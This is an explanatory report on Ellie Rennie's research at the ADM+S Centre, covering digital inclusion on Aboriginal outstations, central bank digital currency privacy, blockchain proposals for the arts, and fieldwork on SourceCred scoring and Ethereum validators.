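# Ellie Rennie's research on automated decision-making at the ADM+S Centre

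## Rennie's role at the Centre and early work on trust and automation

Ellie Rennie is a professor in the School of Media and Communication at RMIT University in Melbourne. She studies how groups govern themselves through software. She is also an Associate Investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a research centre shared by several universities. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems to make decisions, or parts of decisions, that people or institutions would otherwise make. Examples include programs that calculate welfare payments and programs that choose the stories in a newsfeed.

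A few other terms recur in her work. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, which follow fixed rules to agree on its contents. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, such as by releasing a payment as soon as two of three named people approve it. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes some of its decisions and payments through smart contracts, often after its members vote. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It learns from a large amount of text and then answers questions and produces writing. Rennie's main method is ethnography, which means studying a group by observing and taking part in its life over a long period.

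### What ADM+S is

The Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal agency that funds university research, has funded ADM+S since 2020. RMIT hosts the Centre, which also involves seven other Australian universities and 20 partner organisations, including Telstra, the Australian Red Cross and Google Australia. The Centre's *Annual Report 2025* lists 230 members. The Centre aims to make automated decision-making responsible, ethical and inclusive. It defines responsible decision-making as "informed and alive to its social consequences", ethical decision-making as following clearly defined rules and principles, and inclusive decision-making as engaging the public and bringing broad social benefits.

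ADM+S treats an automated system as a combination of data, machines, institutions and people, and runs a research program on each. Researchers in the Data program study how organisations collect, store and use data. Those in the Machines program ask how values such as fairness and accountability should work in system design. The People program covers those who make, operate and adapt automated tools, and the inequalities that shape how they do it. The Institutions program broadly covers law, courts, markets, private contracts and technical protocols such as blockchains. Rennie's subject fits most easily in the Institutions program, although the Centre's membership lists do not place her in any program.

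The programs share four focus areas: news and media, mobilities (transport, energy and migration), health, and social services. The Centre chose these areas partly because decision-making technologies are already common in them, and partly because governments and communities have long regulated them to manage major social risks.

Sources disagree about when the Centre's funding ends. The ADM+S home page gives the funding period as 2020 to 2026, while UNSW, a member university, gives the end date as 2027 in *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*. According to the official grant record, the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), the original term ran from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2026. The ARC later moved the seven-year term to its current dates, 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027.

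The same record lists the grant as A$31.8 million. In a July 2021 variation, the Australian Research Council (2021) listed it as A$34.96 million, which is 10 per cent more. Australia's goods and services tax is also 10 per cent, so the two figures are probably the same grant without and with the tax.

### Associate Investigator and Chief Investigator

Rennie works part-time and is not taking on new research students, according to RMIT University's *Ellie Rennie* profile. She is also a Research Director of Metagov, an international research network that studies how online communities govern themselves.

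Rennie is listed as an Associate Investigator at ADM+S, a title below Chief Investigator. The Centre's *Chief Investigators* and *Associate Investigators* pages describe the roles in similar terms. Chief Investigators "lead and drive" the research programs and focus areas, while Associate Investigators "lead and contribute to" them. The 2025 annual report shows a clearer difference in governance, with eleven of the 22 Chief Investigators and none of the 42 Associate Investigators on the executive committee, which oversees strategy, staffing and budgets. Three Associate Investigators were promoted to Chief Investigator in November 2025.

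The Australian Research Council's rules also suggest this. Its *Linkage Program Grant Guidelines* (2021), which cover a later round of centres, list only Centre Director, Chief Investigator and Partner Investigator as categories of named participant, so Associate Investigator is probably a title that centres confer themselves.

As an Associate Investigator, Rennie co-leads ADM+S's *The Use of Automated Knowledge in Organisations Project* with the economist Jason Potts, a Chief Investigator. The project studies how generative AI changes organisations. The Centre's page does not list her on the team for another project, Critical Capabilities for Inclusive AI, although her earlier research on digital inclusion might suggest that she is involved. That project concerns the skills and knowledge people need to use AI tools.

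### Funding and affiliations

Two grants are associated with Rennie's work on automation. The ADM+S grant went to RMIT for the Centre as a whole. The Australian Research Council (ARC) also awarded Rennie a Future Fellowship (FT190100372) for her own project, "Cooperation through Code: The social outcomes of blockchain technology". The ARC's official record, *Cooperation through Code* (2019), lists the fellowship's value as A$927,662 and its term as 20 May 2020 to 19 May 2025. The ARC approved the fellowship six weeks before it approved ADM+S.

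The RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub is a research centre at RMIT University. Rennie is a member, according to ADM+S's *Ellie Rennie* profile. She ran the fellowship across the Hub and RMIT's Digital Ethnography Research Centre, combining ethnography with analysis of code and reverse engineering. RMIT University's *Cooperation Through Code* page lists her as "Chief Investigator", but this title refers to the fellowship and does not indicate her rank at ADM+S.

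A paper that Rennie wrote as a Future Fellow is not a Centre output merely because she was also an Associate Investigator at the time. The same is true of the reports she wrote for Australian arts agencies.

### Digital inclusion in remote Aboriginal communities

Before she turned to blockchains, Rennie spent years studying why so few households in remote Aboriginal communities had the internet. She began this work in 2009 with the Centre for Appropriate Technology, an Aboriginal not-for-profit organisation, while living in Alice Springs and working for the Swinburne Institute for Social Research.

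The study that followed, the Home Internet Project, centred on three outstations in the Northern Territory. Outstations are small communities on Aboriginal land, where families have a direct ancestral connection to the place. The largest had about a hundred permanent residents and the smallest had twelve. Rennie, Hogan and colleagues (2016) reported in *Internet on the Outstation* that six in ten adults there had never used the internet when the work began in 2010. The project, which predated ADM+S, supplied households with computers, satellite internet, training and maintenance, and the researchers followed what happened until 2014. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network paid for the first phase, the Aboriginals Benefit Account for equipment and training, and an ARC Linkage grant for the later social research.

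In *Home Internet in Remote Indigenous Communities*, Rennie, Thomas and colleagues (2015) found that households would rather go without the internet than sign a satellite contract, even though satellite was cheaper. Where they had mobile coverage, they bought pre-paid mobile broadband. The evidence included the 2011 census, in which 40 per cent of Barkly Shire households in areas with some mobile coverage had an internet connection, compared with 4 per cent in areas with none. The researchers also interviewed about 100 people from half the households in Ali Curung, a larger community with mobile coverage. Every interviewee who paid for internet access used pre-paid mobile.

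The census gap alone is weak evidence about billing, because partnerships between government and industry had extended mobile coverage to larger communities, which were also more likely to have a public computer room. The Ali Curung interviews give more direct evidence about choice, since people there could have had satellite for less. The outstation trial suggests a reason. Satellite providers took a monthly payment by direct debit, and in the first six months about half the computer owners struggled to keep enough in their accounts to cover it. Some lost their connection, temporarily or permanently.

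In *Demic Deal-Breakers and the Statistical Imaginary of the Digital Divide*, Rennie (2015) drew on this fieldwork to challenge the habit of defining digital exclusion through statistics, which can miss the social and practical reasons why a household stays offline. She also worked on measurement. APO's *Ellie Rennie* page, in an online library of policy research, lists the 2019 and 2020 editions of the Australian Digital Inclusion Index among her reports. The Index measures access, affordability and digital ability across the country. It is now an ADM+S project, and Rennie is not in its current team.

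The obstacle on the outstations was largely an administrative rule about when and how to pay. Rennie next studied administrative rules and what happens when software applies them.

### The 2018 talk on trust, AI and blockchains

On 26 September 2018, Rennie spoke in Melbourne at an Australian Academy of the Humanities workshop on trust. She spoke with Julian Thomas, a co-author of the outstation research who later became director of ADM+S. They appeared under the names of the Digital Ethnography Research Centre and the Blockchain Innovation Hub, fourteen months before the ARC approved the Centre's grant.

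In *Trust, AI and blockchains*, Rennie and Thomas (2018) defined ADM as computers making decisions, using technologies such as blockchains and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data), and said it was already reconfiguring public services. They began by arguing that governments cannot easily regulate activity they cannot see, and that AI and blockchains make more of it visible. The talk's simplest example is the Paradise Papers, 13.4 million leaked files on how some of the richest companies and individuals avoided tax. Going through them by hand would have taken enormous effort, so the Australian Taxation Office used language-processing software to index them and extract names.

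Rennie and Thomas argued that visibility at that scale and speed changes the timing of regulation, because an agency can watch an activity continuously instead of inspecting at intervals or investigating after the event. The same systems also let institutions coordinate, which matters because many separate bodies share the work of regulating in a modern economy. Rennie and Thomas called the technologies "trust-minimising". They took the phrase "co-operation without trust" from the social scientists Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi. It means that parties can work together without having to trust one another, as long as something else makes the arrangement reliable.

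The work of AUSTRAC, the federal agency that tracks money laundering, shows how this might work between institutions that guard their data. Someone who wants to move suspect cash overseas can spread the transfers over several banks, so that each bank sees only a fragment of the pattern. To find the whole pattern, AUSTRAC and its partners in the Fintel Alliance, a joint body of government and industry, apply data-matching and machine learning across the banks' separate records, using privacy-preserving technology to protect the data. Once AUSTRAC has established a case for suspicion, it can ask the banks to identify the customers. Its staff then continue the investigation by hand, which may lead to action by law enforcement.

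The software flags customers, and people decide how to respond. The banks cooperate without opening their customer files to one another, but they and their customers still have to trust the matching system. Rennie and Thomas's slides describe only the design of the method, with no figures on how many real offenders it found or how many innocent customers it flagged.

The second example, the platform dutyof.care, deals with ordinary compliance. Organisations whose staff or volunteers work with children have to know that each person holds a valid clearance. A manager might check the certificate at hiring and again some years later, and miss a cancellation in between. The platform's designers intended it to catch such cancellations. It checks official sources, such as Victoria's database of Working With Children Checks, to detect whether someone's clearance has expired, lapsed or been revoked,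 and records the result in a smart contract. Only organisations with "an appropriate relationship" to the person can see the result.

This is continuous regulation in a very literal form, but it is quite different from the AUSTRAC case. AUSTRAC's system uses machine learning to look for suspicious patterns and, as Rennie and Thomas describe it, involves no blockchain. The dutyof.care platform looks up a known fact and records it on a blockchain, and its description mentions no machine learning. Calling both "trust-minimising" technology highlights their common effect on institutions but obscures a difference in how they fail. Pattern detection can cast suspicion on someone who has done nothing wrong, while a smart contract can preserve an error from the database it relied on and cannot determine by itself which relationships are "appropriate".

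Rennie and Thomas put a question beside the statement that AI and blockchains minimise trust: "displacing institutional functions/protections?" An institution that checks people's records may also hear an explanation, correct a mistake or use discretion, and someone who loses a clearance through a clerical error depends on all of that. If a platform immediately reports the loss to an employer, the person may lose shifts before any official has looked at the file.

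The slides contain no answer to the question. The two implications listed at the end are both gains: better cooperation between institutions, including continuous compliance, and new opportunities for non-government bodies to provide services. Rennie took up the unanswered part in her fellowship. One of its stated aims was to find out whether blockchains and similar shared ledgers change "the dynamics of accountability and risk" for civil society organisations. A charity that relied on dutyof.care to vet its volunteers would be an example.

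## Digital money and reports for Australian arts agencies, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, Rennie wrote about automated emergency payments from governments to citizens, and automated royalties and grants for artists. Both require someone to run the system that records the payments, and that operator gains some power over its users. She did most of this work at the RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub.

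### Emergency payments and central bank digital currencies

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money that a central bank issues, whereas the money in an ordinary bank account is a commercial bank's promise to pay. When someone taps a card, the banks exchange messages and update their records, but the shop receives no central bank money. With a CBDC, a government could send people the digital equivalent of cash.

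Rennie and Steele (2021), in *Privacy and Emergency Payments in a Pandemic*, considered how this might help in a crisis such as COVID-19 and how much privacy people would lose. Stacey Steele works at Melbourne Law School. Rennie held her ARC Future Fellowship at the time.

By June 2020, 131 countries had committed to paying people directly during the pandemic. Governments used tax records and social security systems to find and pay recipients, which proved slow. In the United States, some relief payments reportedly stalled because the software relied on a programming language that had not been widely used for decades. American lawmakers made three proposals for digital wallets or a digital dollar, so that the Federal Reserve could pay people itself.

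Rennie and Steele saw several advantages in a CBDC. Shops would receive their money at once, without waiting for a batch of card payments to clear or risking a later reversal. People could still reach their money if a commercial bank's systems failed, provided they had a working connection. Sending money to relatives or to a disaster area overseas could become much cheaper. A government could also program payments, for example by using a smart contract connected to the tax system to pay each worker an amount based on their usual income.

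### One payment through three designs

When a government owes an emergency payment to a café worker whose employer has closed, the country's choice among three designs determines who learns about the payment.

In the direct model, the worker has an account at the central bank. The government tells the central bank to credit it, and the money arrives immediately. She can then spend the money much like cash, with no commercial bank between her and the shop. Because the central bank keeps the accounts, it can see who she is, how much she received and where she spends it.

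The Bank of England proposed a platform model, in which the central bank runs a core ledger and licensed private companies deal with the public. The worker opens an account with one of these companies, which checks her identity and collects the information that anti-money-laundering rules require. The payment goes through the central bank's ledger to her account with the company. The company knows her name and can see her transactions. The central bank also records them, but her account could appear on its ledger under a pseudonym.

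In a synthetic CBDC, a licensed company keeps its customers' funds at the central bank and issues its own stablecoin against them. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a steady value, usually that of a national currency. When a worker is paid in the company's stablecoin, the company can see who she is and what she buys. The central bank would probably not need to see each purchase. Rennie and Steele gave Diem, a stablecoin project that Facebook had set up, as an example of a possible issuer. A technology company in that position could add payment records to what it already knows about its users.

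Some central banks argued that the synthetic version is not a CBDC, because the user has no claim on the central bank. Rennie and Steele included it because regulators would still require the central bank or another state body to match the funds. Real systems can fall between the categories. China's central bank issues its digital currency, as in the direct model, but state-owned commercial banks build the wallets.

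The direct model has practical problems for central banks, which have little experience serving the public. The Bank of England thought private companies would do that better. An analyst writing for New Zealand's central bank warned that commercial banks might lose deposits as households moved their money.

The choice of model also affects who can receive payments. About a billion people worldwide, including 14 million adults in the United States, are outside the commercial banking system, and a CBDC might help them receive emergency money. But a platform or synthetic CBDC still requires an account with a private company, so it may exclude the café worker, as a bank does, if she has no identity documents or cannot afford bank fees. A direct account might avoid a credit check, but she would still need a device, a connection and probably some proof of identity. Rennie and Steele said the CBDC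 debate had "glossed over" how much digital exclusion governments would have to resolve first. Rennie had seen a similar problem on the outstations, where the billing method cut some households off.

The direct model is probably the most promising for people without bank accounts, but it also lets the central bank see the most about what they buy.

### The four losses

Rennie and Steele described the privacy risks of a CBDC as four "losses": of anonymity, liberty, individual control and regulatory control.

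Cash leaves little record of who paid whom, and none of the three models would match its anonymity. Rennie and Steele acknowledged that cash is not perfectly private either, since shops can sometimes refuse it and authorities can track withdrawals and deposits. The Bank of England said it had no specific mandate to provide anonymous payments. A group of central banks said that a system that processes a large number of payments at once may have to compromise on privacy techniques that need a lot of computing power.

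The loss of liberty could come from how a state used the records. Authorities could use them to find money launderers and enforce sanctions, which is part of why a direct CBDC appeals to governments. But they could also watch ordinary people more closely than cash allows, or coerce a person or firm by stopping their payments. In a centralised system, the central bank would probably have to enforce the privacy rules too, even though it would have the most access to the data.

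Payment records are also valuable to companies. People lose individual control when a business uses their records for its own purposes, such as charging different customers different prices. Loyalty cards and existing payment systems already raise this concern, and a synthetic CBDC could worsen it by letting a large technology company issue the money.

A country can lose regulatory control if its people use another country's CBDC. The foreign government may be able to monitor them, and their own regulator may be unable to protect them. Rennie and Steele cited the Schrems II judgment of July 2020, in which the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States. They also included the risk that countries could escape sanctions by using CBDCs to avoid SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international payments.

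Sanctions fit awkwardly under privacy because a state that evades them is escaping surveillance, while the other losses mostly involve people coming under more of it. Rennie and Steele accepted that some surveillance scholars might prefer to treat this category separately from privacy.

They chose the word "losses" because "trade-offs" suggests that privacy is something to bargain with. Some bargaining still seems unavoidable, because a completely anonymous CBDC would conflict with current rules against money laundering and most of the article's remedies would only reduce the losses. Central banks could promise to keep issuing cash. Lawmakers could require agencies and companies to get the user's consent or a court's permission before looking at financial data, and could ban its commercial reuse. Rennie and Steele also returned to AUSTRAC's privacy-preserving data-matching from the 2018 talk.

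Rennie and Steele concluded that users of a central bank digital currency were unlikely to have the anonymity of cash, but might have more privacy than existing commercial payment systems offer. They did not test a working system, so any gain in privacy would depend on a design that still has to be built.

### Australia's decision on a CBDC

Australia has no central bank digital currency for households and businesses (a retail CBDC). In 2024 the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) and the federal Treasury found that a clear public interest case for one had yet to emerge. They reaffirmed this on 3 September 2026 in *Retail Central Bank Digital Currency in the Australian Context*.

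For the 2026 assessment, the research agency Verian ran 33 focus groups with 239 people across Australia. Most participants struggled to see how a retail CBDC would benefit them. About 30 per cent were indifferent and another 40 per cent liked the idea in principle. Among people with strong views, more than twice as many said it was "definitely not for me" as said they "would love it". These percentages come from group discussions, so they are only a rough guide to national opinion.

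Participants worried more about identity theft and the safe storage of their data than about anonymity. They also felt they had little control over what companies collected, which is similar to the loss of individual control that Rennie and Steele describe. Most did not believe that a CBDC would be more private or secure than the digital payments they already used.

The RBA and Treasury also considered innovation in payments, the risk of Australians switching to foreign digital money, and the use of cash. Cash made up 15 per cent of payments in 2025, up from 13 per cent in 2022, and the government has committed to keeping it available. Rennie and Steele had also recommended this, though for privacy reasons. The speed of emergency payments, the original problem in 2020, was not among the main considerations, and the decision leaves it largely unresolved.

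The RBA is now concentrating on money that financial institutions exchange with one another. In its media release *RITS Consultation and Retail CBDC Update*, the RBA invited views on how its settlement services could support markets in tokenised assets (assets in the form of digital tokens).

An emergency payment also requires a decision about who should receive it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* consultation concerned how federal agencies automate such decisions. A royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt recovery scheme, had earlier called for a consistent framework. Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the government made such a framework one of its AI safety priorities in July 2026. Kate Chaney MP's separate *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which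 entered parliament on 7 September, would make a framework mandatory.

### The 2019 proposal for an "industry utility"

Rennie, Potts and Pochesneva (2019) had already considered who should run a shared payment system. Their paper, *Blockchain and the Creative Industries*, proposed that Australia's cultural institutions support artists through shared digital infrastructure as well as grants. The public bodies Screen Australia, the Australian Film, Television and Radio School, and the Australia Council for the Arts had asked the Blockchain Innovation Hub for this "provocation paper" to start a discussion.

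Between 2011 and 2016, employment in creative services grew three times as much as the general workforce, but average incomes fell for people working in screen, music, performance, publishing and visual art. Administration also took time away from creative work. Only half of the professional artists in a 2017 survey rated their business skills as good or excellent, and many could not afford a lawyer or manager.

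Music royalties can go missing because the international code system that identifies recordings is not linked to the one that identifies compositions. Staff have to re-enter the codes in different databases, and composers do not always receive what recordings of their work have earned.

An industry utility is shared infrastructure for one sector of the economy, like an electricity grid. Rennie and colleagues called their hypothetical version the Australian Creative Blockchain. It would hold a register of works and contracts and use smart contracts to divide payments among the people entitled to them. Cultural institutions would develop and use it together, with the cooperation of collecting societies, which gather royalties for artists.

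In one of the paper's examples, a band considering an offer from a record label first checks the label's sales history on the blockchain. The two sides then put their terms into a smart contract and use the same platform to contract with the songwriters, producer, manager and concert promoter. When people stream a song or buy a ticket, the money goes to the smart contract, which pays each party its share. In another example, an Indigenous artist paints a songline belonging to a whole community. Part of the income could go automatically to a shared fund, and the community would decide how to spend it.

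Rennie and colleagues gave an economic reason for public provision. A system like this is expensive to build and becomes more useful as more people join, so one provider is likely to dominate. A private consortium could then shut out competitors and charge high prices. They acknowledged that the prospect of those profits would also encourage a consortium to build the system. They did not settle how to pay for a public version and recommended further study.

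Rennie and colleagues also admitted that streaming services and other companies could fix many of the problems without a blockchain, by using open standards and sharing data, but had been unable or unwilling to do so. This weakens the proposal, because the band gets paid automatically only if those companies connect to the new system. They suggested starting with works whose creators control all the rights, and having public arts organisations use the technology in their daily business. If enough artists joined, the larger companies might feel pressure to follow.

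The paper's most impressive figures come from Microsoft, which reported that a blockchain system for Xbox royalties had cut the time its staff spent reconciling accounts by 70 per cent. But Microsoft runs the platform where the games are sold, whereas an arts utility would need data from many companies with competing interests.

### The 2022 study of Web3

Three years later, Rennie returned to the subject for the Australia Council. *Developments in Web3 for the Creative Industries* (Rennie and Holcombe-James, 2022) examined how artists were using blockchains. Web3 refers to online services built on blockchains, where users can deal directly with one another. Many of the artists used non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique blockchain records that can show who owns a digital artwork or other item.

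Rennie's fellowship paid for much of the research. ADM+S funded her co-author, Indigo Holcombe-James, although the Blockchain Innovation Hub published the study. The Australia Council partly funded a legal chapter, which Rennie wrote with the art lawyer Alana Kushnir.

The researchers asked how Australian artists were using Web3 and how artists around the world had influenced it. They reviewed the literature, surveyed creative practitioners in Australia and interviewed 20 artists and technologists. They relied on secondary sources for information about museums and galleries.

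Of the survey's 110 eligible respondents, 28 used blockchain technology themselves, four had worked with someone who used it for them, and 78 did not use it. Twenty-six respondents, including two who relied on others, had used it in their creative work. Of the 25 who answered a question about income, 18 had earned money from it. One visual artist said it provided a full-time income. Street artists and commercial designers were among the early adopters, and some said they could finally make money from their own art.

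Forty of the 78 non-users said they "definitely won't" use blockchains in future. Their objections included the environmental cost, the economic model and a belief that NFTs were a scam.

Rennie and Holcombe-James warned that the sample was small and unrepresentative. Several industry figures had also shared the survey on social media and urged opponents of blockchain to respond. The results therefore cannot show what proportion of Australian artists use or reject the technology. The earnings figure is similarly weak because it covers very few people and counts any amount of income. In their conclusion, the researchers called the objections "narrow views", which seems unfair to artists who had given environmental and economic reasons.

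The report's cases show how uncertain the income could be. The Buku-Larrŋgay Mulka Centre, a First Nations art centre, sold NFTs based on works by two artists, hoping to raise enough to keep the physical artworks in the community. By March 2022 it had made just under A$9,000. The daily revenue of Axie Infinity, a game in which players earned money by selling NFTs, fell from about US$17 million to US$10,000 in roughly a year.

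It also remained unclear whether Australia's resale royalty applied to NFTs. The law gives visual artists 5 per cent of the price when a dealer or gallery resells their work for $1,000 or more. The Copyright Agency, which collects the royalty, had tested a blockchain for tracking physical works from three Aboriginal art centres. It found that the technology could automate some of the work, but people needed better ways to ensure the information they entered about each artwork was accurate.

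By 2022, Rennie had moved away from the idea that public institutions needed to lead. The 2019 paper had called for a coordinated approach, but she and Holcombe-James now concluded that coordination was "happening from the bottom up", through new technical standards and tools for group decisions. They found that Web3 had not replaced the established cultural economy, but some musicians and artists were already using DAOs to run record labels and art collectives.

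## Fieldwork in online communities governed partly by software, 2022 to 2024

For her fellowship, Rennie studied online groups governed partly by software. A program might count votes, divide money or penalise members who break the rules, while members debate everything else in chat rooms. In *Creative contributions to the development of blockchains*, she listed validators, contribution tools and DAO governance among her continuing case studies. The communities she studied included SourceCred, which paid its members according to a calculated score, and Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants can lose money if they break its rules or go offline.

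### Research by chat bot

Anyone can read the votes and payments on a public blockchain, but the arguments behind them usually happen elsewhere. Many take place on Discord, a chat platform where each project typically has one server divided into many channels. In *Towards a participatory digital ethnography of blockchain governance* (2022), Rennie and six co-authors, including Michael Zargham of the firm BlockScience and Joshua Tan of Metagov, proposed a way to study these discussions.

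Ethnographers traditionally rely on their own notes, but one person cannot follow every channel on a busy server or know in advance which remark will matter. Members often use pseudonyms, so a researcher who wants to quote someone may have no name to put on a consent form. Margheim writes in *Experiments in Informed Consent on a Fandom Discord Server* that getting informed consent from enough people seems "manifestly impracticable" in many internet studies.

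Rennie and her co-authors used a purpose-built Discord bot, the first version of Telescope, and asked community members to flag relevant exchanges, such as an argument over a budget. The researchers may use a post only if its author and the project both consent. They also run their own Discord server, where members can talk to them and join focus groups. RMIT University's *Crypto-Governance Observatory* page describes this arrangement and names Rennie as the project's leader at RMIT. Her collaborators came from universities in Europe and the United States, BlockScience and the research database Govbase. Metagov has since demonstrated Telescope alongside KOI, a protocol for linking an organisation's records, in *Computer-Aided Ethnography using Telescope, Obsidian, and KOI*.

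RMIT University's *Crypto-Governance Observatory participant information* sets different consent terms for the researchers' own server, where anyone who joins agrees that the researchers may collect and quote their posts. Participants must be over 18. They can withdraw by messaging a bot, but only during data collection. If they do, the researchers leave all their comments out of any publication. The researchers link comments to Discord handles and advise people who want anonymity to use a handle unconnected to their real identity.

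The researchers may thank randomly chosen participants with an NFT, but only those who supply an Ethereum wallet address are eligible. Ethereum transactions are public, so supplying an address could weaken the anonymity that a separate handle offers. Participants would have to trust the researchers to keep the address and the handle apart.

The bot also affects which posts the researchers see. Members choose what to flag, and an author who looks bad in an argument has a reason to refuse consent. The collection is probably better for understanding how members interpret disputes than for measuring how common they are.

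The researchers designed the method to accompany an analysis of the community's software, so that they could map the "governance surface" of a protocol. This term seems to mean the parts of a protocol that people can change, who can change them, and how. In SourceCred, that would include the settings used to calculate a member's score and members' debates about those settings.

### How SourceCred calculated a score

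SourceCred is open-source software that scores people's contributions to a shared project and pays them accordingly. The score is called "cred", and the payment is a digital token called "grain". The community that built SourceCred also used it to pay its own members.

The software first builds a contribution graph, a network in which each person and each contribution, such as a forum post or a change to the code, is a point (node). The links (edges) between nodes record relationships, such as who wrote a post or whom it mentions. Most of the data comes automatically from Discord, the forum software Discourse and the programming site GitHub, though people can add other work by hand.

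The community then sets node weights, which determine how much new cred a contribution creates, and edge weights, which determine how that cred is divided among the people and contributions linked to it. SourceCred's *How Cred Works* advises communities to reward likes instead of posts, because rewarding posts would let people earn cred by filling the forum with low-effort messages.

The scoring method is a modified version of PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank treats a node as important if other important nodes link to it. *SourceCred* (2020), published by Protocol Labs Research, one of the project's backers, explains the modifications. The software adds a "seed" node, which supplies cred to the contributions the community has chosen to reward. Cred flows from there along the links, and every node returns a fixed share, called alpha, to the seed. The calculation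 finds the balance at which each node receives as much cred as it passes on.

Suppose Ana writes a forum post that mentions Ben, and another member likes it. The community has decided that a liked post creates 3 cred and that writing a post counts twice as much as being mentioned in one. Alpha is 0.1, so the post returns 10 per cent of its cred to the seed and sends 60 per cent to Ana and 30 per cent to Ben. For simplicity, Ana and Ben return all their cred to the seed, and the example includes only the seed and three nodes, omitting the extra ones that SourceCred uses to track people's scores from week to week.

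At balance, the seed and the post each have a raw score of 0.345, Ana has 0.207 and Ben has 0.103. These add up to 1. The software converts them to cred with this formula:

cred = raw score × (total cred created ÷ combined raw score of the people)

Ana's cred is 0.207 × (3 ÷ 0.310), or 2, and Ben's is 1.

In 2020 SourceCred distributed 15,000 grain a week. It paid out 20 per cent according to the cred each person had earned that week ("fast" payments). The other 80 per cent went to people whose total pay was below their fair share, based on all the cred they had ever earned ("slow" payments).

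If Ana and Ben were the only members, Ana would receive 10,000 grain in the first week and Ben 5,000. Suppose the community then decides that a mention should count as much as authorship, and in the second week Ana writes another post just like the first. The software applies the new weights to the old post too, so Ana and Ben each have half of all the cred.

| Grain paid | Ana | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
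| Week 1, fast | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Week 1, slow | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Week 2, fast | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Week 2, slow | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| Total | 15,000 | 15,000 |

Ana's weekly pay for the same work falls from 10,000 grain to 5,000. SourceCred's designers wanted scores to change retroactively so that a community could reward work it had overlooked and take cred away from cheats. But a later change of weights can also reduce members' future payments, so they cannot be sure what their work will earn.

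### What happened in practice

LaLonde and Benton, two major contributors, later described the results in *PIG* while proposing improvements to the software. They wrote that SourceCred distributed more than US$2 million to several communities during an experiment that ran from mid-2019 to 2022. They said that participation reliably increased when a community used cred to distribute tokens, but that the initial excitement often gave way to frustration.

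SourceCred could reward and amplify "problematic social dynamics", and some contributions earned more cred than most members thought they deserved. These problems were worst on Discord and Discourse, where contributions are less structured than code. Communities could adjust the weights, but many struggled to. Some lacked the technical expertise, some could not get the results they wanted, and others could not agree on what to change.

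LaLonde and Benton gave no figures for any of this except the money distributed. They wanted to revive SourceCred and had little reason to exaggerate its faults, so their complaints are still fairly persuasive, but their praise needs more caution. They cited Rennie's ethnography of the experiment, *The CredSperiment* (2023), as an in-depth record.

SourceCred's main defence against cheating was to make its code, data and weights public, so members could see how someone had gained an unfair score and change the rules. This openness would have been of limited use to a community that could not work out which weight to change, or could not agree to change it.

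The project eventually lost its funding and could no longer pay its developers, although some communities kept using the software. The code index ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the main repository to February 2023.

### Contribution systems

Rennie and Potts used the term "contribution system" for a kind of economy that rewards people for contributing without hiring them or buying their work. Their paper *Contribution Systems* compares it with firms, markets and commons. Like a firm, a contribution system organises production for a purpose, but it doesn't rely on contracts. Like a market, it is open to anyone, but the people in it don't exchange things. Like a commons, such as a shared pasture, it pools resources on an egalitarian basis, but it also rewards individuals. Rennie and Potts, who called this combination "an economic platypus", added that contribution systems calculate value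 without prices and pursue goals without leaders or owners.

SourceCred fits the first comparison well. The Open Co-op's *OPEN 2020 Webinar* page describes it as a way to pay people without interviews or employment contracts. It was also easy to join, since new people could earn some cred just by attending the weekly community call.

The claim that there is no exchange is harder to defend. Members could not buy, sell or transfer cred, but they could sell grain, and Protocol Labs supported the project by buying it directly from contributors. In its description of the software on the code-sharing site npm, SourceCred wrote that grain gives sponsors "the ability to influence Cred scores". A planned feature, "boosting", would have let anyone permanently commit grain to a contribution to increase its weight, so a sponsor could have used money to change how the community valued someone's work.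 Members did not trade their work at an agreed price, but there was still exchange around the scoring system.

It is harder to say whether communities set prices. When a community decides that writing a post counts twice as much as being mentioned in one, it sets a relative value, much as an employer might set two pay rates. But nobody knows in advance what either contribution will be worth in grain, because that depends on what everyone else contributes.

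SourceCred had no owner in the ordinary sense, but it depended on funders, and people who understood the weights had more control than others. Rennie and Potts's distinction is more useful for explaining how members got paid than for describing the whole organisation, which still needed buyers for its tokens and developers to maintain its code.

### Validators on Ethereum

Ethereum has its own currency, ether (ETH). *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024), which Rennie co-wrote with many others, classed Ethereum as a "digitally-constituted" organisation, meaning one that people govern through software, hardware or protocols, but not as a DAO.

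Participants called validators keep Ethereum's records. They deposit money and vote on which records are valid. Rennie ran a validator at times as part of her fieldwork, and received both rewards and penalties. In *Machine politics* (Rennie, 2022), an essay about what holds such a network together, she drew on Ethereum's rules and argued that the validators form a culture of their own. The journal volume is dated 2022, but the essay cites works from 2023 and 2024, so she must have finished it later. Her Future Fellowship supported the essay.

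Ethereum is permissionless, meaning anyone may join without approval. A person who wants to run a validator deposits 32 ETH, alone or with others, and keeps a computer online with up-to-date software. The network activates the validator and gives it an identifier. A pseudo-random process then selects validators to propose new blocks (batches of records) or to vote on them, which Ethereum's developers call "attesting".

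Nobody can reject an applicant, although the 32 ETH deposit is far more than most people can afford to lock up. Validators are controlled more strictly once they have joined. A validator that is slow or offline can lose money instead of earning it. One that tries to rewrite the blockchain's history, or votes for two competing blocks at once, may have its deposit "burnt", or permanently removed from circulation.

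For a block to become final, validators holding two-thirds of the total deposits must agree on the state of the chain at regular checkpoints. If validators holding more than a third of deposits are offline or voting incorrectly, blocks stop becoming final and the network enters an "inactivity leak", as it briefly did in May 2023. During a leak, the software gradually reduces the deposits of inactive validators until the active ones hold two-thirds of what remains.

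Suppose validators with 60 units of deposits are online and those with 40 are offline. The online group has 60 per cent of the total, less than the two-thirds needed to finalise blocks. If its deposits stay the same, the offline deposits must fall to 30, because 60 is two-thirds of 90. The offline validators therefore lose a quarter of their deposits before the network can finalise blocks again.

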